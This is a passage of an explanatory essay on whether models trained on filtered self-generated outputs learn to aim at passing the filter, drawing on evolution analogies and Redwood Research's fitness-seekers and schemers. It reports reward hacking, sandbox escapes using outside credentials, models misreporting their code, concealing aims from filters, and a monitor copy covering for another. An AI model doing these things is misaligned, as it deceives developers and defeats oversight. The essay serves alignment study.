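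It can also be hard to tell an attack on the reward from a misreading of the task. One model, told to make a function run as fast as possible, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. One commenter thought this looked more like an attack. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward, as a camera would be, and that the model had left the reward calculation alone. A filter that kept programs with low measured times would accept the trick whichever commenter was right, and training would make it more common.

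These cases concern models from 2025 or earlier, trained with reinforcement learning. They show that models can learn to satisfy a test in ways that defeat its purpose, but not whether the models wanted to satisfy it. A model's motivations may also change during deployment, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns against assuming that they will stay the same.

### What the human case can prove

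Others have used evolution, Turner's counterexample, to predict how AI will turn out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains. They argue partly that training does not guarantee the intended aim, just as natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes but still produced people who are happy to use condoms.

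Wanting children, as many people do, is different from wanting to spread one's genes. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page accompanying the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a technology that lets people trade away their genomes for longer and healthier lives. They expect some people to hold out at first, but nearly everyone to accept once the technology is cheap and reliable. They think people would still want families, but few would mind losing the DNA. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares describes an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who wanted genetic fitness above all would find that offer hard to beat.

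These examples support the modest claim well. They depend on selection that acts on results and a later change in what is possible, and filtered self-training can have both. They support the stronger claim much less, because humans are a single case and a very different process produced them.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals that anyone could fail to meet. It then restates the argument to avoid this problem: evolution is like a loss function, humans don't want to minimise that loss, and so AIs will not want to minimise theirs. This conclusion is too strong, because the human case shows only that AIs might not want to.

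### Whether evolution is the right comparison

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) lists three parts of the comparison between evolution and the building of AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's. First, an automatic outer process searches for an inner algorithm. Second, the outer process does most of the design work, so people are puzzled about how the result works. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, as a person can answer a question without waiting for further generations to evolve. Byrnes argues that AGI is unlikely to be developed in a way that fits all three.

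Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the program code that engineers write. Learning during a person's lifetime then corresponds to training, and the adult to the trained model. The question is then whether people want the reward signals in their own brains. Some do, to a degree, but most people also care about friends, children and many other things. Some of Turner's critics add that human brains do much more than learn from reward, which makes people an uncertain guide to trained networks as well.

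Filtered self-training has all three parts Byrnes lists. A training program adjusts the weights, nobody designs the resulting computations by hand, and the finished model can answer questions with its weights fixed. Byrnes was forecasting how people would build AGI, so the objection doesn't apply to a method that already fits the description. Byrnes also expected difficult problems with a system's aims under either comparison.

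*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) addresses a different part of the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow much faster than its training could have built them, as human abilities did once people could learn and build civilisations. Pope argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. One relevant difference is that the filtered loop passes on acquired characteristics, while biological evolution does not. But a sudden jump is only one way a model could leave the conditions of its training. In CoinRun, moving a coin was enough, so doubts about a sharp left turn do not undermine the modest claim.

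### Fitness as a measure

Sotala (2023) objects to the argument's premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. The breeder lets all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third reproduce. The light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the light variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark one a fitness of 32.5.

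This breeder wanted light moths, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was after high fitness. The two fitness figures describe how strongly the breeder's choice favoured one variant. Sotala makes the same point about nature. When soot blackened English cities, birds caught pale moths more easily and dark ones became common. When the air cleared, the pale ones returned. Fitness was a measure of what was happening throughout, while the colour that selection favoured changed from pale to dark and back.

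Sotala then draws the opposite lesson, because humans still care about sex, children and status, which selection favoured. People have always limited their families, if necessary by infanticide or neglect, so contraception hasn't broken a link that used to hold. Family size has depended on how useful children are, and farmers have had larger families than foragers, for whom children are a burden. Unlike nature, AI developers also keep their selection criterion constant, so Sotala expects a trained AI to be more likely to keep doing what they selected it for.

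The distinction between a measure and a target carries over exactly to filtered self-training. The filter tests for something like a correct answer, and an output's fitness describes the effect of that test. Aiming for correct answers is different from aiming for a place in the training data, and Sotala's argument gives a reason to expect a policy to aim for correct answers.

The constant criterion is less reassuring than Sotala suggests. A loop with a fixed filter does have one, but so did CoinRun, where the agent still learned to move right rather than seek the coin. Keeping a criterion constant doesn't help an agent distinguish it from things that always accompany it. Others have replied to Sotala that conditions often change in reinforcement learning too, especially when several agents train together, and that the argument from evolution doesn't depend on a constant target.

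### Trainers as breeders

The essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) compares gradient descent to selection by a breeder rather than by nature. Developers choose the prompts and the scoring rule, just as breeders choose the animals' surroundings and which of them reproduce. The useful test of dog breeding is whether dogs behave well towards people, not whether they maximise their genetic fitness, and on the whole they do behave well. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and most attacks come from breeds that people selected for aggression.

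The essay argues that gradient descent should do even better, partly because it doesn't depend on useful variations appearing first. Networks can also represent complicated ideas that no genome contains, such as what people would want from a companion. And developers can choose what to reward, whereas people sometimes find cruelty or cheating rewarding.

Filtered self-training has the feature the comparison depends on, since developers write both the prompts and the filter. But they can select only for what the filter can detect. A developer who wants honest solutions picks ones that look honest, much as a breeder who wants loyal dogs picks ones that act loyally. In the experiment with honest programming solutions, careful selection of this kind still produced a model that cheated more. The precision of gradient descent doesn't remove the problem, because training reinforces whatever else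 the selected solutions contain just as precisely.

Dogs are also a limited test because most still live in the conditions people bred them for, with owners who feed and control them. The later change in environment that the argument assumes has hardly happened. The essay acknowledges this difficulty and describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that replace people with ideal owners, who love and play with them more than any human could. It also recommends studying trained models directly, since no animal is a close precedent for them.

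Natural selection can favour AI systems that put their own survival first only if whole systems compete and leave copies of themselves. *The Selfish Machine* quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's warning that it will favour such systems if people program AGI incorrectly. The weights in an ordinary filtered loop don't compete or leave copies of themselves. In such a loop, a wish to survive would spread only if it made outputs more likely to pass the filter.

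### Cannell's case for evolution's success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) denies that evolution failed to align humans with reproductive fitness, and rates humans as more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to turn creatures away from reproduction, there should be ruins left by intelligent species that stopped having children, and nobody has found any. Many people, including nobles who cared about their bloodlines, have deliberately pursued something close to fitness. In Cannell's view, individuals who want no children don't count against this because the species is the right unit to judge.

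Commenters objected that natural selection increases the share of some genes relative to others, not the number of a species' members. A gene that slightly helps its carriers reproduce can spread to every member of a species, even if each copy slightly harms the whole species and the species then dies out. Judged by how well they spread their genes, people often fail, since many knowingly choose to have fewer children than they could.

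Cannell's argument depends on variation and continuing selection, which filtered self-training lacks after release. A species contains millions of varied individuals, and selection never stops, so if too many people lost interest in children, the descendants of those who hadn't would replace them. A filtered loop corrects a model in a similar way while the loop runs, because habits that stop passing the filter become rarer. Once developers stop filtering and release the model, this correction ends, and every copy has the same weights.

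In reply to Cannell, Byrnes argues that everyone should accept the modest claim, and also that training can sometimes produce a model that wants the reward, since at least a few people do want to maximise their genetic fitness. Without knowing the learning algorithm, Byrnes declines to give a probability that a model will fail badly at what its reward measured. Even a model that wants something closely related to the reward may achieve little of what the reward measured. The more power a model has to change the world, the more situations it can create in which it gets what it wants without achieving what the reward measured.

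Byrnes adds that the history of evolution is equally consistent with selection for many different things, such as copies of genes in physical DNA, copies in either DNA or accurate simulations, or copies in anything that works like DNA. If people one day moved their minds into computers, they might succeed completely by one of these standards and fail completely by another. Cannell replies that this hasn't happened, so it isn't evidence about how evolution turned out.

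In filtered self-training, developers can see this ambiguity from the start, without any new technology. A filter that keeps only the answer 155 is equally consistent with a policy that aims to give the true difference, the answer on file or the answer the developers expect. If someone had typed 165 into the file by mistake, a policy with the first aim would fail, and one with the second could pass only if it had a way to know about the mistake.

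## Policies that know about the filter

The lesson about sugar and the kibbutz rests on four premises, and the one about knowledge fits language models worst. Natural selection had shaped what people want long before Darwin published the theory in 1859. But a language model learns about exams, graders and fine-tuning from its pretraining text, so some of its attempts in the first round of filtering may already include guesses about what the developers will keep.

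A model can explain rejection sampling without aiming to have its own outputs selected. But the knowledge makes that aim possible, and filtering can then make the aim more common wherever it raises the pass rate.

To try to pass the filter, a model has to recognise that it is in training and guess what the filter tests, and it can get one right and the other wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, but wrongly concludes that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, when the intended response is to refuse. After reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, such reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

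In a filtered loop, a policy that guesses wrongly about the filter passes less often, so filtering selects for policies that guess well or don't guess at all. The model never sees whether an attempt passed, so only changes to its weights can correct a bad guess.

### Three kinds of policy with the same record

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by Alex Mallen, sorts the policies that would do best in training into three families. One is fitness-seekers, which want influence over the released model, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as passing the filter. Another is schemers, which have a more distant goal and want influence as a means to it. For example, a schemer might want later models to recommend one company's products, and solve the clock problem correctly so that training doesn't change this preference.

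Policies in the remaining family are mixtures of proxies with no single aim, which Mallen calls "kludges". One might combine a preference for tidy arithmetic, a habit of agreeing with the user and a tendency to write whatever satisfies a program's tests, which together happen to produce outputs that pass the filter.

All three kinds of policy write 155. If they pass equally often on every training prompt, filtering leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Even a thousand correct answers would give an observer no evidence about which kind of policy wrote them, because each kind was equally likely to produce those answers.

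On this account, the outcome depends on what Mallen calls "implicit priors", which are whatever makes training more likely to produce one policy than another that passes just as often. A single aim that applies to every prompt may have an advantage over a mixture, since training strengthens it on every prompt. A schemer also has a single aim, but it has to work out that passing serves that aim. Mallen suggests that if the schemer never uses this step during training, the step may gradually disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. That seems plausible only for a schemer that has stopped checking whether passing serves its aim. If it goes through the step before each answer, training on the answers that pass strengthens the step along with everything else that produced them.

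Hiding an aim can also backfire in filtered self-training. Suppose the model that favours one company's products expects the filter to reject a biased recommendation, so it gives a neutral one. The neutral recommendation passes, and the developers train the next model to imitate it. If the model had given the biased recommendation, the filter would have discarded it, with no direct effect on the weights. Hiding the aim makes more sense under reinforcement learning that also lowers the probability of failed attempts.

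Mallen doesn't think fitness-seekers are certain to arise. Developers have techniques that let a model with the intended motives pass the filter almost as often as a fitness-seeker. One is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the misbehaviour that a faulty filter would reward. The comparison also assumes that training has reached the behaviour that passes most often. After three rounds of filtering, a model may still be far from that behaviour, and most of its motives may predate the first round.

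The three kinds of policy can behave very differently after release. A mixture of proxies keeps its habits, including those that no longer make sense. A schemer uses whatever influence it has gained. It is less clear what a fitness-seeker does once there is no filter left to pass, though Mallen thinks it may well act as if it were still in training. So a developer can't assume that two models that cheat on programming tests equally often would misuse a new power in the same way.

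Mallen has since pointed out that the three-way scheme explains motives by what training selects, and so leaves out reflection, in which a model thinks about its own aims and changes them. Mallen says reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. Much of what people want comes from culture and deliberation, not directly from ancestral selection, and models that remember their work and communicate with each other might change in similar ways after release.

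During self-training, a model can also reason its way to a new conclusion about what it should want. If the attempt containing that reasoning passes the filter, the developers train the next model on it. This can happen once even if the filter doesn't favour the conclusion, but the conclusion will spread on average only if attempts containing it pass more often than others.

### What it could mean to be selected

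An animal that aimed at fitness would aim at having descendants. An output has none, and nothing in the loop quite fills the role of a gene. A policy that "wants to be selected" could therefore want at least four different things:

- its output passes the filter;
- its output enters the training set;
- training makes the disposition behind the output more likely;
- a later model, perhaps the one that the developers release, has that disposition.

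Ordinary training choices make these aims favor different outcomes. For example, developers may limit how many answers each prompt contributes. If nine of ten attempts at an easy problem pass and the developers keep four of the nine at random, each passing attempt has a 44% chance of entering the training set. The limit makes no difference to a policy that aims only to pass. A policy that aims to enter the training set would prefer other attempts to fail, because its correct answer would be certain to be kept if only three others passed. If all nine answers show the working, a policy that aims to spread that habit has no reason to care which four the developers keep.

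These differences matter when a copy of the model does the checking. Redwood Research discusses one copy of a model watching another for misconduct. A copy that cares only about its own reward gains nothing by covering for the other. But a copy that wants their shared weights to stay in use might keep quiet, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw both copies.

Developers can also leave the reasoning out of the training loss, much as the ROSS experiments left out passages that were not worth imitating. Suppose an attempt at the clock problem reasons about which answer the checker has stored and then writes 155. The attempt passes and enters the training set, but training does not directly reinforce the reasoning about the checker. That habit can still change somewhat because the reasoning and the answer share weights.

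Redwood Research makes a related distinction within a single attempt. In basic reinforcement learning, the return determines how strongly training reinforces the action at step t:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy might aim at the return on its current action and ignore the reward for the attempt as a whole. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two are equal at every step, so both aims lead to the same behaviour. Filtered self-training on whole texts meets these conditions because one verdict applies to every token. Training on the answer alone does not, since a policy that sought only to reinforce its current reasoning step would gain nothing from a correct answer. Redwood Research suggests that such narrow aims might be safer, because a single action can hardly achieve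 anything drastic.

When developers restart training each round, they discard the last model's weights, and any disposition in them disappears unless training on the saved texts produces it again. Those texts continue to affect every later model, though each text has less influence as the collection grows. If developers instead continue from the last weights and discard the old texts, a disposition can last even though no later model trains on the text that strengthened it.

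Behaviour might also pass to later models outside the training loop. OpenAI writes its specification of model behaviour to cover at most the next three months, and Anthropic expects to revise its own. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* nevertheless argues that the behaviour companies choose for present models will strongly influence future ones. If so, a policy that aims to shape later models could influence them well beyond any one training loop.

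### Awareness of tests in recent models

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also tested models in a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosed computer environment, with tasks that mostly required escaping from it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The fall could be due to better conduct or to better recognition of tests.

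Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the company's tests of the model, also reports how often awareness of a test seemed to affect a concrete choice in automated audits. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the share was 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the essay, cheema criticises Anthropic for saying very little about which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model might refuse more requests because it suspects a test, or take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The audits are also artificial, so 43% is not an estimate for everyday use.

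A model can recognise a test and adapt to it without having a stable aim of passing. It would have such an aim only if the same preference guided its choices across many different tasks, including tasks where that preference conflicted with its usual habits.

### Announcing a new criterion

In CoinRun, the experimenters separated two explanations by moving the coin. With a language model, experimenters can change the filter's criterion and tell the model about the change. Suppose a filter has favoured worked answers for several rounds, and the developers now state in the prompt that this round's filter will keep only bare answers. The model should switch to bare answers if its policy aims at passing the filter, but it should keep writing out its working, at least at first, if it is following a habit.

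Developers also train models to do what prompts suggest, so a model may write a bare answer because it takes the announcement as a request. To control for this, experimenters can have the user ask for a full explanation, so that helping the user and passing the filter require different answers. A second control uses the same announcement but says it applies to another model's outputs.

Suppose the model normally shows its working in 90% of answers. This falls to 40% with the announcement about its own filter, and to 80% with the announcement about another model's filter. Mentioning bare answers then accounts for 10 points of the 50-point drop, and the model's belief that its own outputs will be filtered accounts for the other 40.

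The developers could also vary what they say will happen to outputs that pass. A policy with one of the four aims should follow the new criterion only while achieving that aim depends on it.

| Announced fate of passing outputs | Aim to pass | Aim to enter the training set | Aim to strengthen a disposition | Aim to shape later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers record the pass and delete the text | follows | ignores | ignores | ignores |
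| Text joins a training set that nobody will use | follows | follows | ignores | ignores |
| Text trains one model, then developers delete both | follows | follows | follows | ignores |
| Text trains all later models | follows | follows | follows | follows |

A mixture of habits should behave the same way in every row. The test is less reliable for identifying schemers, because a policy that wants influence over later models for its own sake and one that wants it for some further purpose should both respond only in the last row. A schemer that recognised the experiment might also hide its aim by keeping its old habits.

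All of this depends on whether the model believes the announcement. Redwood Research discusses this problem for "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, but it may not if it suspects that the developers will interrupt and train the behaviour away. Developers could try to earn a reputation for keeping such promises, but Mallen doubts that this will always work.

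Training against the test makes matters worse, because the model may learn to disbelieve the offer without changing its aim. A model that aims to remain in use would not accept the offer anyway, since misbehaving might stop its release. Developers who keep removing the policies that fail such tests may therefore be left with policies that are harder to detect. Mallen writes that companies in a race must release a model with visible problems, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind.

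The closest experiments from 2026 changed what the prompt said about measurement but not the criterion. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal test in which models worked in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

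The result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 as well, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. A fixed habit that ignores what the model believes about its situation can't easily explain Fable 5.2's change. But an aim to score well is only one alternative explanation. The line may have hinted that cheating was unwelcome, much as a sign about speed cameras reminds drivers of the limit. The line also didn't specify which behaviour would score well or what would follow from a good score.

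In peralice's other tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a benchmark, about a third of the rate of the next-best model, Opus 5.5. It still exploited a flawed grader in a task not built as a trap, and it sometimes misreported the numbers its own code used. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

The company Irregular tested how well GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, obeyed restrictions. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory, word for word, although the instructions explicitly prohibited this, and used the code to reach correct answers. This looks like an old habit that persisted despite a new rule, but a policy that aimed at passing might do the same if it expected the grader to check only the answer. Irregular classed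 the violations as reward hacking. It warned that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the rule-breaking, and a filter that checked only correctness would reward them. GLM-5.3 is only indirect evidence about such filters because, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its training included a reinforcement learning method that works on attempts one at a time. A test could separate habit from aim by announcing that the grader also rejects copied code, and then rejecting it.
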